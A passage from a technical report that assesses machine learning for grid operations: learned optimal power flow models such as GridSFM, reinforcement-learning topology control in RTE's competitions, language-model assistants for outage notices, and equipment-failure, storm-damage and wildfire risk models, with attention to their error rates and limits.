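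The faster design does not guarantee that supply matches demand at each node. In one version for the 793-node grid, total supply was within 1.3% of total demand, but the average mismatch at individual loads was about 15%. Surpluses at some nodes offset shortages at others in the total, but on a real grid they can do so only if the lines can carry the power.

Giraud and colleagues also added a penalty for worst-case violations during training. For the faster design on the largest grid, the penalty reduced the guaranteed limit on voltage violations from 53 times the normal voltage to 35% of it. The largest violation in the test data was 5%, and the guaranteed limit may overstate the true worst case because the method relies on approximations. But grids commonly keep voltage within about 10% of normal, so a limit of 35% is too loose for approval.

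The penalty can only reduce the violations it covers. In the slower design, it covered plant limits but not line limits, because a separate program calculated the line flows. On the 300-node grid, the largest line overload in the test data rose by almost half after the developers added the penalty.

### When the network changes

Neither set of guarantees covers a line outage, because both assume a fixed network. A graph neural network can take the grid's layout as an input and pass information between nodes along the lines that connect them, so one model can serve many grids. Microsoft Research released such a model, GridSFM, in May 2026. In an earlier paper also called *GridSFM*, Yang, Britto and colleagues (2026) report an average cost error of 3.35% on new cases from 54 grids in the training data.

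GridSFM's cost error rose to 13.99% on a 6,470-node grid absent from its training data, a clear case of distribution shift. The model also estimates whether any permissible dispatch exists, and it classified all 750 cases on this grid as infeasible, although 355 were feasible. Further training on 1,000 solved cases from the new grid cut the cost error to 1.12% and made the feasibility estimates accurate again.

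Losing one line had much less effect. On the unseen grid, the cost error was 14.24% with a line out and 13.99% with the network intact. After the extra training, which included no line outages, the error with a line out was 0.93%. The model card, Microsoft's *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), reports a similar result for a 500-node grid, where outages raised the cost error from 1.14% to 1.44%.

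These results are less reassuring than they look, because they measure cost. Losing one line out of thousands barely changes the total cost of generation, but it can double the flow on the line beside it. Yang and colleagues' feasibility test is more relevant. In that test, the model missed 22.5% of the artificial cases in which tight line limits left no permissible dispatch. These tests are also easier to pass than the N-1 rule, because they allow a new dispatch after the line is out.

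*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, November 2026) is an outside test of GridSFM that checked the limits directly. The test covered 500 scenarios, including outages, on each of two synthetic grids. The table below gives the results for the 2,000-node Texas grid. The imbalance is the largest gap between supply and demand at any node, reported as the median over the scenarios.

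| Extra training cases | Median cost gap | Largest imbalance at a node | Scenarios with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% |
| 10 | 0.87% | 164 MW | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.36% | 56.5 MW | 17.9% |

The version with 100 extra cases is best on cost alone, but the version with 1,000 has smaller imbalances and fewer overloads. Kemabonta and colleagues selected the latter using a different set of validation cases, which may explain its larger cost gap. On the 500-node South Carolina grid, every version overloaded at least one line in every scenario, and even the best version overloaded a median of 32.

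GridSFM was also only modestly faster than conventional solvers on the ordinary processor used in the test. It took 1.32 seconds on the Texas grid, compared with 6.25 and 3.39 seconds for two conventional solvers, and its answers still needed correcting.

### Warm starts and unit commitment

A warm start avoids these violations because the solver computes the final solution, but it gives up most of the speed gain. Yang and colleagues found that GridSFM's predictions made the solver 1.66 times as fast on average, though they slowed it down on 13 of the 54 grids. Even starting from the exact answer made the solver only 2.72 times as fast, since it still has to confirm that the answer is optimal.

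Kemabonta and colleagues found smaller gains. On the South Carolina grid, GridSFM trained on 1,000 extra cases made the solver 1.55 times as fast, compared with 1.48 times when the solver started from the ordinary DC solution. On the Texas grid, the DC start was better, at 1.17 times against 1.12. Without the extra training, GridSFM's predictions made the solver almost four times slower in South Carolina. One Texas run with a learned starting point exceeded its two-minute limit, which would matter in a process that repeats every five minutes. Vendors who claim a speed-up should therefore report how it compares with a DC start and how many runs timed out.

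Warm starts have done better in unit commitment, where the unaided solver wastes more time. *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (2019) describes a method that looks up similar past problems and fills in only some of the on/off decisions, leaving the solver to complete the rest. The solver ran 4.3 times as fast on average, close to the theoretical maximum of 4.9, and every completed starting point was optimal. Filling in more of the decisions worked less well because the solver often could not complete them into a valid schedule.

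In *Unit Commitment Predictor With a Performance Guarantee* (2023), using predicted on/off decisions for power plants as a starting point for the solver's search made the solver 1.7 times as fast. Treating the predictions as final, which skips that search, made it 4.5 times as fast, but the resulting schedules cost 5% more.

A compromise is to fix only the model's most confident decisions. In the study of EPRI's benchmark, a plant was kept off in any hour when a policy trained by reinforcement learning gave it less than a threshold probability of running. The threshold ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the solver made the remaining decisions. Because the solver cannot start a plant that the policy has ruled out, its certificate of optimality covers only the schedules that remain, not the original problem. If the policy was trained on mild winters, it may rule out a plant that the grid needs in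 a cold spell.

Buyers should also check how much of the real problem a test included. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (2026) found a large speed-up on a model of the Irish system, but the model assumed perfect forecasts and had no transmission limits.

### Can repair replace the solver?

The argument for repairing a network's predicted dispatch is that a dispatch that obeys every limit is safe, however the software produced it. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (2023) builds the repair into the network as a set of formulas, so the network learns to make predictions that become low-cost dispatches after repair. The method handles reserve requirements and works on grids with tens of thousands of nodes.

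Formulas work well for balancing supply and demand. If supply is 2 MW short, a formula can share the shortfall among plants in proportion to their spare capacity, and no plant will exceed its limit. Line limits are harder to handle because, in the earlier example, the same formula would give part of the 2 MW to the distant plant and could overload the line again. The 2023 paper left line limits and the AC version to future work.

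More recent methods handle the AC version. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) describes a neural network that corrects the DC solution. It was 40 times as fast as solving the AC problem, with a cost gap below 1% and very small average violations. When a line is out, the correction starts from a DC solution recalculated for the changed grid. Bhan and colleagues' method finds the permissible dispatch closest to the prediction. It came within 0.57% of the optimal cost on 10,000-node systems, after extra training on only 100 solved cases. Kemabonta and colleagues did not test a repair step, so the violations they found are not evidence against Bhan and colleagues' method.

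But this kind of repair is itself an optimisation that includes all the AC limits, so it still needs a solver. The search is faster because it looks for the nearest permissible point instead of the cheapest. The repair succeeded for all of Bhan and colleagues' specially trained models. Their proof that it has a single, well-behaved answer applies only when the prediction is close enough to the optimum, and how close depends on a quantity that an operator would not know in advance. A cost gap of 0.57% also comes to about \$50 million a year on a system that spends \$1 million an hour on generation.

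Repairing the predicted dispatch also does not produce prices. A conventional solver finds both the cheapest dispatch and the value of relaxing each limit. In the example, one more megawatt of demand in the city would cost \$50, and one more megawatt of line capacity would save \$30. Market operators need these figures to pay plants, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GridSFM does not predict them.

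The same figures can be used to check a dispatch without solving the problem again. The city's 150 MW at \$50, minus 100 MW of line capacity at \$30, comes to \$4,500, and no permissible dispatch can cost less. The \$4,800 dispatch is therefore at most \$300 too expensive. This check works for any DC problem, even if the prices are only roughly right, although the bound is then looser. The case for doing without the solver would be much stronger if a learned method supplied both a repaired dispatch and a set of prices.

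For live dispatch, the case for keeping the solver is currently stronger. Conventional software already produces a dispatch every five minutes, so a faster answer adds little if it is less certain to be safe. Speed matters more in studies of thousands of possible outages, where a learned model can pick out the cases that need a full solution. Anyone approving a model for this use should still ask how many dangerous cases it labels as safe.

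The solver can fail too, as ERCOT's dispatch program did three times in one week in October 2025. A neural network might be a useful fallback for half an hour if its dispatch were independently checked against the limits. It would need its own checks on incoming data, because the empty values that stopped ERCOT's program could also corrupt the network's input.

### Research, pilots and live use

There seems to be no public record of a grid operator using a neural network to set live dispatch, rather than just to forecast demand. Few operators publish enough detail to be sure. ERCOT's 2025 review listed faster optimal power flow with security limits only as a potential use of machine learning, and described its assessment of the benefits as preliminary. The review attributed the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's results.

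Work on learned dispatch is still at the research stage. Hydro-Québec is taking part in an IBM-led project to develop open-source models of this kind, according to Enlit World's *Grid foundational models emerging*, but the project does not involve a control-room trial. GridSFM is free to download, but Microsoft describes it as a research model trained on simulated data, warns against relying on its outputs without validation, and rules out its use for real-time operational decisions.

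## Automated control of the network in real time

A grid operator can relieve an overloaded line by changing what power plants produce or by changing the route the power takes. Staff now choose routes largely from experience, and researchers have trained programs to choose them automatically. RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, started a series of competitions for such programs, held from 2019 to 2023. All were run in simulation, but they probably provide the fullest public record of how learned controllers fail.

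### Re-routing power by switching

Inside a substation, lines and plants connect to metal bars called busbars. A closed switch between two busbars makes them act as one node. Opening the switch splits the node in two, which changes the paths power can take.

Suppose two plants producing 60 and 90 MW share a substation, which is connected to a city by two lines rated at 95 MW each. The first line has half the impedance (opposition to current) of the second, so it carries twice as much power. It is overloaded at 100 MW, while the second carries 50 MW. Operators can end the overload by splitting the substation so that the 60 MW plant feeds only the first line and the 90 MW plant feeds only the second. Neither plant changes its output, but each now depends on a single line.

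The usual alternative to switching is redispatch, which means changing power plants' output and is expensive. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, put the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €2.9 billion in 2024. Switching costs almost nothing, but there are too many options to check them all. They counted about $10^{19}$ combinations of three substation changes and two line disconnections on one European grid.

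A reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions with a policy, a rule that turns the state of the grid into an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the challenge RTE set up in late 2020. Each scenario lasted a week, in steps of five minutes. The state included the flow on every line and the production and demand at every node. The agent could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and could also adjust plants' output, at a cost. The simulator, Grid2Op, calculated the new flows with the full AC equations. It disconnected any line that stayed overloaded too long and limited how often the agent could act on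 the same equipment. The scenario ended as soon as any customer lost supply. The agent could test an action on the current state before taking it, but had no advance knowledge of demand, renewable output or line failures.

### What won the competitions

The first competition used a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), some of its scenarios contained no overloads, to catch agents that acted needlessly. The late 2020 competition used larger grids and had two tracks. In one, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, and in the other, the share of renewable energy differed from that in the training data.

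A score of 0 meant that an agent did no better than one that never acted, 80 meant that it completed the week, and the last 20 points rewarded lower operating costs. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with averages of 59.26 and 51.06 over 24 scenarios. No team earned any of the last 20 points.

Baidu's agent was only partly learned. Simple expert rules first cut the list of actions to 1,000. A neural network then picked promising actions, and the agent tried these in the simulator before choosing one. Every team in the top ten of either track also checked its actions in the simulator. All teams also used fixed rules, such as doing nothing while no line was close to its limit and returning to the original layout when possible. The runner-up in the renewables track used no learning. It simulated an ordered list of 200 switching actions and scored 49.32, less than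 two points behind Baidu.

Later studies also found that learning added less than the winners' use of neural networks might suggest. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) added N-1 checks and a return to the original layout to a rule-based agent, which improved it by 27% and brought it roughly level with a reinforcement learning agent. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes the method that won in 2022. Its learned policy alone kept the grid running for 50% of all steps, compared with 61% for an agent that simulated every option and took the best. The policy outperformed that agent only when it guided a tree search, which simulates sequences of several actions.

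Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) reported the best recent result in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. They returned to the 14-substation grid and ran it for four simulated weeks at a time. PPO in the table is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Agent | Average share of the four weeks survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing plants' output | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 40.3% |
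| PPO, switching, with added rules and tuning | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% |
| Tree search, reward for survival only | 98.4% |

The top figure is slightly optimistic because it averages the best score from each of four training runs. Without any learned guidance, the tree search still survived about 90% of the time. Zetto and colleagues concluded that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" and suggested that the search and the rules may contribute more to performance than the learned policy does.

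A grid with 14 substations is also much easier to control than a realistic one. In the 2023 competition, which used a 118-node grid, the three best teams scored 58.98, 54.44 and 42.44, according to TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023).

### A reward that ignores the next failure

Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 90 MW each. An agent rewarded for avoiding overloads gets a perfect score, but the grid breaks the N-1 rule because if one line trips, the other has to carry 180 MW and will soon trip too.

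One remedy is to add a penalty for the overloads that would follow each possible outage:

$$r=-\sum_\ell \max\left(0,\;|f_\ell|-F_\ell\right)\;-\;w\sum_\ell \max\left(0,\;\max_o|f_\ell^{(o)}|-F_\ell\right)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the current flow on line $\ell$, $f_\ell^{(o)}$ is the flow after outage $o$, $F_\ell$ is the line's limit and $w$ is the weight on the new penalty. In the example, the first sum is zero. In the second sum, each line would be 80 MW over its limit if the other failed, so the reward falls from zero to $-160w$. The agent must move 80 MW away from the pair to bring the reward back to zero.

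The weight also has to be high enough. Each megawatt moved away reduces the potential overload on both lines and raises the reward by $2w$. If the reward also counts the cost of changing plants' output, at \$30 per megawatt, the agent gains from moving power only when $w$ is above 15. With $w$ at 10, the best policy leaves both lines at 90 MW even though the reward includes an N-1 term. An approver should check what the agent does in a case like this one, because an N-1 term in the formula is little evidence that the agent will prevent such overloads.

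Training on simulated failures is another remedy, because an agent that suffers a blackout after a line trips can learn to keep a margin. The agent would learn very little from failures at their natural rate. If one of the two lines fails on average every 10,000 hours, only about one simulated week in 60 contains a failure. RTE's opponent disconnected one of the most loaded lines at random times. An agent from an earlier competition without attacks scored 58.21 under the old conditions and 19.10 with the opponent active. Baidu's winning agent, which had trained against attacks, scored 71.21 under the old conditions and 61.05 with the opponent active. The two agents also differed in design, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

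Simulated attacks protect only against the failures they include. In the 2022 version of the simulator, the opponent could attack 23 of the grid's more than 170 lines, whereas the N-1 rule covers every major component.

A safety filter leaves the reward unchanged and runs an N-1 check on each proposed action before it takes effect, rejecting any that fails. In the example, it would reject every action that left more than 100 MW on the pair of lines, including doing nothing. The filter can't replace an action it rejects, so the system also needs a fallback, such as a conventional redispatch program.

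Checking every outage for every action takes time, so some researchers use a learned model for part of the screening. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a graph neural network to predict the overload risk after each action, and the agent chooses from a short list. This saves time, although more specialised methods still perform better on the 118-node grid. If the model underestimates a risk, a dangerous action can reach the short list, so the chosen action still needs a final check.

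In Zetto and colleagues' tests, the best-performing survival reward gave one point for each step in which the grid kept running. It clearly beat a composite reward that also counted operating costs, spare line capacity and closeness to the original layout. With the composite reward, the same search survived only about 56% of the time. Zetto and colleagues think the extra goals drew the search away from survival. This is a good reason to use simple rewards when the simulator includes the relevant dangers. If lines never fail in the simulator, the survival reward has the same defect as the overload reward, because a grid with two lines at 90 MW gets the full reward at every step.

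### How the agents failed

Every team failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks in the 2020 track with attacks. Almost all nine were in winter, when demand was highest. Marot and colleagues judged that four were feasible with switching alone and that three also required changes in power plants' output. The other two looked nearly impossible with the tools available.

One of those two was a December week in which the opponent disconnected a major line at 6 a.m. Baidu's agent took 20 actions over the next four hours, some in sequences too complex for people to plan easily, and was the only agent to keep the grid running. It then failed after a further attack that, in Marot and colleagues' view, a human could most probably have handled. That view is hard to reconcile with their judgement that the week was nearly impossible, but the failure is a reason not to assume that an agent that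 does very well on hard problems will also handle easier ones.

A second agent may not be much of a backup. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports on the 2021 competition, which also required agents to raise an alarm when they expected trouble. The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 scenarios, and seven of each agent's eight failures were on the same scenarios. An operator who always picked the better agent for each scenario would have completed only 17.

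Agents can also act too little. The winning agent in the first 2020 competition chose a target layout for the grid instead of individual actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023) explains that small changes in the output of the agent's neural network often left the target unchanged, so the agent tended to keep one effective layout even after conditions changed.

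The largest study of failures is *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* by Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024). They ran three agents on 1,662 one-week scenarios, ten times each, and sorted the 39,635 failures by the condition of the grid just before each one. An agent that never acted failed in 99% of runs, mostly after lines had disconnected. Two agents that combined learning with rules failed in about 70%, and 58% to 61% of their failures belonged to a group in which many substations were no longer in their original layout.

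The switching may have caused those failures, because each split removes alternative paths. But agents that switch will have changed more substations by the time they fail, whatever causes the failure, and runs in this group also lasted longest. Replaying the final hours from the original layout would help to show whether the switching was the cause.

Lehna and colleagues traced 4,057 failures, about one in ten, to a single line. When the opponent disconnected it, the remaining lines could not supply the local demand, and the simulator did not let agents cut off any customers, so the agents' skill made no difference. They called this a design error in the simulated grid. A fair comparison of scores requires knowing how many of the test scenarios are impossible.

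They also trained a model to warn of an approaching failure, and it correctly distinguished failing cases from surviving ones 87% of the time. Half of the test cases were failures, a far higher share than on a real grid. If the same accuracy held for both kinds of case and only 1% of moments came before a failure, 10,000 moments would produce 87 correct warnings and 1,287 false ones. The model was also least certain when a warning would be most useful. Twenty-five minutes before a failure, it still put the chance of survival at 38% on average.

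### From the simulator to European grids

European operators have begun using software to suggest switching plans. However, the two best-documented tools rely on search rather than a learned policy, and neither operates any switches.

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, built a tool that advises staff each evening on the next day's network layout. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes it as covering nine substations in a congested part of the network. The tool calculates flows for every relevant layout with the simplified DC equations, including N-1 cases, then assembles plans for the whole day. About 20 to 30 of these plans get a full AC check in the operator's existing software, and a person chooses among them. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%.

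Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, has a faster tool that planners at two European operators are evaluating. It uses a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes and recombines switching plans and keeps the best. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, the software adds up the megawatts by which lines would exceed their limits after an outage. In one historical case from each operator, the best plans cut this total from 1,269 to 160 MW and from 2,637 to 905 MW. In the second case, a plan with no substation splits cut it to 918 MW. Westerbeck and colleagues expect that operators would prefer this plan because every extra switching action adds risk.

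The weights in the tool's objective matter as much as those in a reward. Each line that would be overloaded after an outage adds 50 penalty points, and each megawatt of overload adds one. A plan that removes 60 MW of overload from one line but pushes another 1 MW over its limit therefore improves the score by nine points, even though it puts one more line at risk. Westerbeck and colleagues expect the formula to change as the operators evaluate the tool.

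Only 16.9% of the candidate plans in the second case passed the full AC check. About a quarter of all candidates failed because they made overloads worse, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement. In many other cases the AC calculation found no solution at all, which may indicate a voltage collapse. The search is partly responsible for the low pass rate, because picking the best of hundreds of thousands of approximate results favours plans with large errors that make them look better than they are. A learned agent that trained or searched on DC flows would have the same problem, so its safety filter should use the AC equations.

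Even with an AC check, Elia's tool does not test short-circuit currents or dynamic stability (whether generators stay synchronized after a disturbance). *InnOpTEM*, the report of a German research project on switching, found that the project's methods could reduce redispatch but that operators still had to check busbar faults, short-circuit currents and flows pushed into lower-voltage networks.

Timing is another difference between simulation and practice. In the first of Elia's cases, only combinations of switching actions reduced the overload. A controller that changes one substation at a time would have to put the grid in a worse state before reaching a better one. If a line failed in between, the grid could be less secure than if nobody had acted. Some equipment also can't be switched remotely.

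At the 2023 competition, speakers from Elia and TenneT described obstacles to using automated control on their own grids. Elia's speaker mentioned faulty and inconsistent data. TenneT's said that its grid model changes constantly and that its tool was "meant to aid not automate" (TU Delft). A changing grid is a particular problem for a trained policy because every new line or long maintenance outage is a distribution shift, whereas a search program starts again from the current model.

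Forecast errors affect both approaches. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) tested planned switching actions in four scenarios that departed from the forecast. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but the rest did not. Staff could run the same test each evening and drop any actions that fail.

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) used TenneT's operational data to find the complete set of best trade-offs between objectives for a full day, within a limited set of network layouts and using the DC power flow approximation. Where such an exact answer exists, vendors should report how close their learned controllers come to it, which is a harder test than beating an agent that does nothing.

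### Language models that read and report

In the control room, language models can search procedures, summarise reports and turn a request into commands for other software. Their errors are usually fluent but wrong statements, which overload alarms do not detect.

Processing outage notices is a natural first use. Plant and line owners send these notices to tell the grid operator which equipment will be out of service, often with conditions in free text. In 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, prepared to test a program called Genie, from the software company OATI, that would help staff search and analyse them. This task doesn't involve operating equipment, but it can still affect the grid because the notices determine which lines the N-1 studies treat as available. Suppose a model extracts six items from each notice, such as the line's name and its return time, and gets each one right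 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 6% of notices will contain at least one mistake, or about 12 in a day with 200 notices. A pilot should therefore count the notices that contain mistakes as well as the wrong items, and separately record the errors that would have changed a study.

In the United States, the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, is paying for grid tools. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) lists grid operations, faster connection studies and real-time support for operators among the tools' purposes. One project, led by Arizona State University, will build an AI tool for planning scenarios, according to *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (ASU News, 2026). It is meant to reduce instability and speed up infrastructure planning, which is very different from controlling a live network.

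The Department of Energy counted 297 projects across all fields of science in the Genesis Mission's first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). These awards provide no information about error rates. Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading a separately announced \$14.2 million AI project on managing the grid, with partners including the Long Island Power Authority (Harrington, *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*, September 2026).

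China's two largest grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, have presented language models intended partly to help dispatchers. A "dispatch assistant" might look up a procedure, draft a switching order for a person to approve, or send the order itself. An error in looking up a procedure can mislead a dispatcher, while a wrong order sent without approval can black out a district. An announcement that a company has such an assistant doesn't show which kind it is, so it isn't evidence of live control.

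Agents that call power-flow software are potentially more reliable, because the software does the physics instead of the language model. If an operator asks whether a line can go out for maintenance tomorrow afternoon, the agent selects a model of the grid, removes the line, runs the calculation and writes up the result. The software will correctly solve whatever case it receives, so the errors to look for are in the setup and the report. For example, the agent might load the morning forecast instead of the afternoon one, or remove a different line with a similar name.

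An agent might also run the wrong study. For the two lines carrying 90 MW each, a calculation with the network intact would show no overloads and a highest loading of 90%. An agent that reported this as "safe" would repeat the mistake of the badly specified reward, even though its numbers were accurate. When an AC calculation finds no solution, it may return no list of overloaded lines, and an agent that checks only whether the list is empty will report that the network is safe.

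Developers can test for these errors with requests whose correct answers are known, including some for which the calculation should fail. They should score the agent's commands as well as its final text, since an agent can reach the right conclusion from the wrong case. An agent restricted to a copy of the grid model cannot change the live network, but people can still change it based on the agent's answer. Each answer should therefore state which forecast, network model and list of outages the agent used.

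## Predicting equipment failures, storm damage and wildfire risk

Utilities also use machine learning to rank equipment by its risk of failure, so they can decide what to replace, and to forecast storm damage, so they can decide where to station repair crews. They also estimate the chance that a line will start a fire, which helps them decide where to rebuild lines and when to cut the power as a precaution. Failures, severe storms and fires are all rare, which makes these models hard to train and easy to misjudge.

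### Ranking equipment by risk of failure

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, estimates the chance that each transformer, wooden pole, fuse or other piece of equipment will fail during the fire season, from June to November. For transformers, the most useful inputs include age, peak load and temperature. Planners use these estimates to help decide what to inspect and replace. Most of the equipment models use XGBoost, the tree-based program that forecast demand well at PJM.

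The table shows some test results from PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024). AUC is the chance that the model ranks a device that failed above one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged devices that failed, averaged over different cut-offs for flagging.

| Equipment | Failures per fire season | Fires started per failure | AUC | Average precision |
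|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,960 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.21% |
| Wooden pole, electrical failure | 467 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.44% |
| Fuse | 299 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53% |
| Capacitor bank | 45 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.49% |

The transformer model ranks transformers by risk fairly well, but almost none of those it flags will fail during the season. This is normal when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transformers will fail this year, and a model flags 80 of them but also 5% of the other 9,900. It raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct.

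The model classifies 9,485 of the 10,000 transformers correctly, an accuracy of about 95%, but overall accuracy does not show how well it predicts failures. A model that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate and catch no failures. Buyers should therefore ask how many failures the model catches and how many of its alarms are right.

The model is useful despite its many false alarms. A flagged transformer has a 14% chance of failing, compared with 0.2% for the rest, which is enough to justify an inspection. Replacing all 575 flagged transformers makes sense only if preventing one failure is worth more than about seven early replacements.

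PG&E's model for capacitor banks, which help keep voltage steady, is barely better than guessing, although these devices start more fires per failure than any other type. PG&E's working theory is that its yearly inspections and prompt repairs prevent the failures that give warning, so those that remain are hard to predict. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the model for voltage regulators was trained on fewer failures (154, compared with 215) and still reached an AUC of 0.62.

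PG&E drew its training and test cases from the same years, so the test scores are weak evidence of how well the model would perform in a season with unusual heat or wind. An approver should ask for a test on a full season excluded from the training data.

### Predicting storm damage

The University of Connecticut runs a storm model for Eversource, New England's largest energy delivery company. The model combines weather forecasts with data on trees, land cover, power lines and past outages to predict how many places on the network a storm will damage. Eversource uses these predictions, issued from five days to six hours before a storm, to place repair crews.

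*Power Outage Prediction and Grid Resilience* (Cerrai, 2026) reports a median error on past storms in Eversource's territories of 38% for rain and wind, 38% for thunderstorms, 67% for winter storms and 33% for extreme storms. For a windstorm that damages 1,000 places, a typical forecast would be off by 380. The model covered 82 storms in 2025.

Other models predict how many customers will lose power in each district. *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) presents one for Detroit, with an average error of 67 customers per census tract. For three summer storms, most of the model's predictions were below 60 customers per tract, which is less than the average error. The study recommends using the model to identify high-risk areas, not to predict exact counts.

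Test scores for storm damage models depend heavily on how the developer chooses the test cases. A random split puts some counties hit by a storm in the training data and their neighbours in the test set. The model can then learn how bad the storm was from neighbouring counties, which it could not do before a real storm.

Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured the effect of data leakage on 28 days of widespread outages along the US East Coast. When they split the data randomly into training and test sets, predictions of the share of customers without power were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The error rose to about 8 points when they held back a whole event at a time for testing. Hurricanes were the only type of storm for which the models consistently beat a baseline that gave every county the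 same figure. Models that predicted the number of customers without power, rather than the share, did not meaningfully beat the baseline for any type of storm.

That baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because it used the actual average for the test cases, which nobody knows before a storm. But the models also had an easier task than they would in practice, because they used reconstructions of the actual weather instead of forecasts. According to Essus and colleagues, UConn's published studies from 2019 to 2022 held back whole storms for testing, so random splitting did not inflate their results.

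### The miss in Tropical Storm Isaias

Tropical Storm Isaias hit Connecticut on August 4, 2020. UConn's forecast for the utility Eversource had risen from 500 to 1,000 damaged locations on August 1 to 3,000 to 6,000 on the morning of the storm. The final forecast from a second model, from the weather company DTN, was 989 to 1,648. The storm damaged more than 21,000. Essus and colleagues classify UConn's model as tree-based machine learning, but the regulator's decision does not describe how DTN's worked.

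PURA, Connecticut's utility regulator, called the UConn and DTN models "ineffective, and potentially even detrimental" to storm preparations. According to PURA's figures, UConn's last forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 to 7, and DTN's by a factor of 13 to 21, so PURA exaggerated when it described the forecasts as too low by "several orders of magnitude".

The main error was probably in predicting how much damage the winds would do, rather than in the weather forecast. PURA found that DTN had the storm's track right by August 3 and its gusts reasonably right in most areas. According to the Eversource Energy Center's *Vulnerable Trees, High Winds, Other Factors Combined for Unusually Severe Storm Damage* (2020), drought and insects had weakened the trees, which were also in full leaf. The most comparable storms in the data were Sandy, which came in late October when trees had fewer leaves,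 and Irene, which brought more rain. The centre, the UConn laboratory that builds the model, also blamed local pockets of extreme wind.

This was a distribution shift, because the model had no data on that combination of wind, leaves and weakened trees. It was also a known weakness. Connecticut Public Radio's *Creating A More Perfect Storm Outage Prediction System* reported that the same model had failed to predict the severity of an earlier October storm. Cerrai shows that UConn's separate model for extreme storms was not in use across Eversource's territories until 2021.

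Before the first model run, Eversource had classified the coming emergency as Level 4 (lower numbers are more serious). It did not move to Level 3 until the evening after the storm struck. PURA concluded that the low forecasts had apparently reinforced the original decision. United Illuminating, a smaller utility, had forecasts from the same two models but used them only for narrow questions such as coastal flooding, and it prepared for Level 3 from July 31.

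Eversource had about 300 field crews at work on the afternoon of Storm Isaias and about 790 two days later. It rejected criticism of its preparations but conceded that the storm did more damage than predicted, according to Connecticut Public's *Eversource Says Storm Isaias Criticism 'Not Accurate'* (2020).

### Estimating the risk that a line starts a fire

A wildfire model has to estimate the chance of an outage, the chance that the outage starts a fire, and the damage the fire would do. PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) multiplies the three:

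$$\text{risk}=P(\text{outage})\times P(\text{ignition}\mid\text{outage})\times\text{consequence}$$

The second factor changes the ranking considerably. PG&E's transformers fail about 44 times as often as its capacitor banks but start only 1.6 times as many fires. PG&E estimates the chance that an outage starts a fire with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, using inputs such as the type of failure, the ground cover and the dryness of the vegetation. In tests, the quarter of outages that the model ranked as most likely to start a fire included 80% of those that did. Since about 3.8% of all outages in PG&E's data started fires, roughly 12% of the outages in that top quarter did.

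The third factor is the least certain. PG&E derives it partly from fire simulations, and its planning models use 571 days of severe fire weather from 2003 to 2022. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board examined how the state's three large investor-owned utilities estimate the consequences of a fire. Its report, *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), warned that such historical days may not include every realistic extreme.

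The fire-spread equations, which are not machine learning, have a similar problem. They come from laboratory tests equivalent to field winds of up to about 30 miles per hour, while gusts during the Los Angeles fires came close to 100. The board advised caution about using the resulting risk values in cost-benefit analysis and recommended that utilities compare rankings based on average damage with rankings based on the worst cases.

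San Diego Gas & Electric told the board that adding more extreme scenarios would barely change its averages. That may be true of its simulations but not of real losses. A draft white paper from the CPUC, California's utility regulator, discusses an argument that the average fire size keeps growing as data accumulate, because the largest fires cause most of the losses.

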